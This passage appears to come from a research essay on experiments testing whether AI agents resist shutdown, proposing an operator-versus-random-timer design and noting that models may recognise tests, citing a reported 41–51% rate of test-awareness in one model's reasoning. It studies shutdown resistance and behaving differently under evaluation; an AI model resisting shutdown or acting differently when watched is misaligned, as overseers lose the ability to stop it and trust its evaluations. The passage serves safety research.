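A better test would keep the instructions the same and vary only what the shutdown reveals about the agent's work. Either the operator would stop the agent after inspecting its work, or a timer would stop it at random. An agent that defers because it is uncertain should resist the timer more than the operator, as Rob had reason to wait for Alice but not for the thunderstorm, whereas an agent that only ranks instructions should treat both alike. The requests in ShutdownMod differ in wording and apparent authority as well as in their stated reasons, so they cannot be used to separate these effects.

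All these experiments give the model a task and then interrupt it. They don't show what a model would do for a goal it had acquired in training, and a sentence in the prompt might not affect such a goal. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In evaluations by Apollo Research, reported in OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Biyani and colleagues found that their SWE-chat tests were harder for other AI systems to distinguish from real use than their benchmark tests were, but they did not measure whether the tested models noticed they were being tested.
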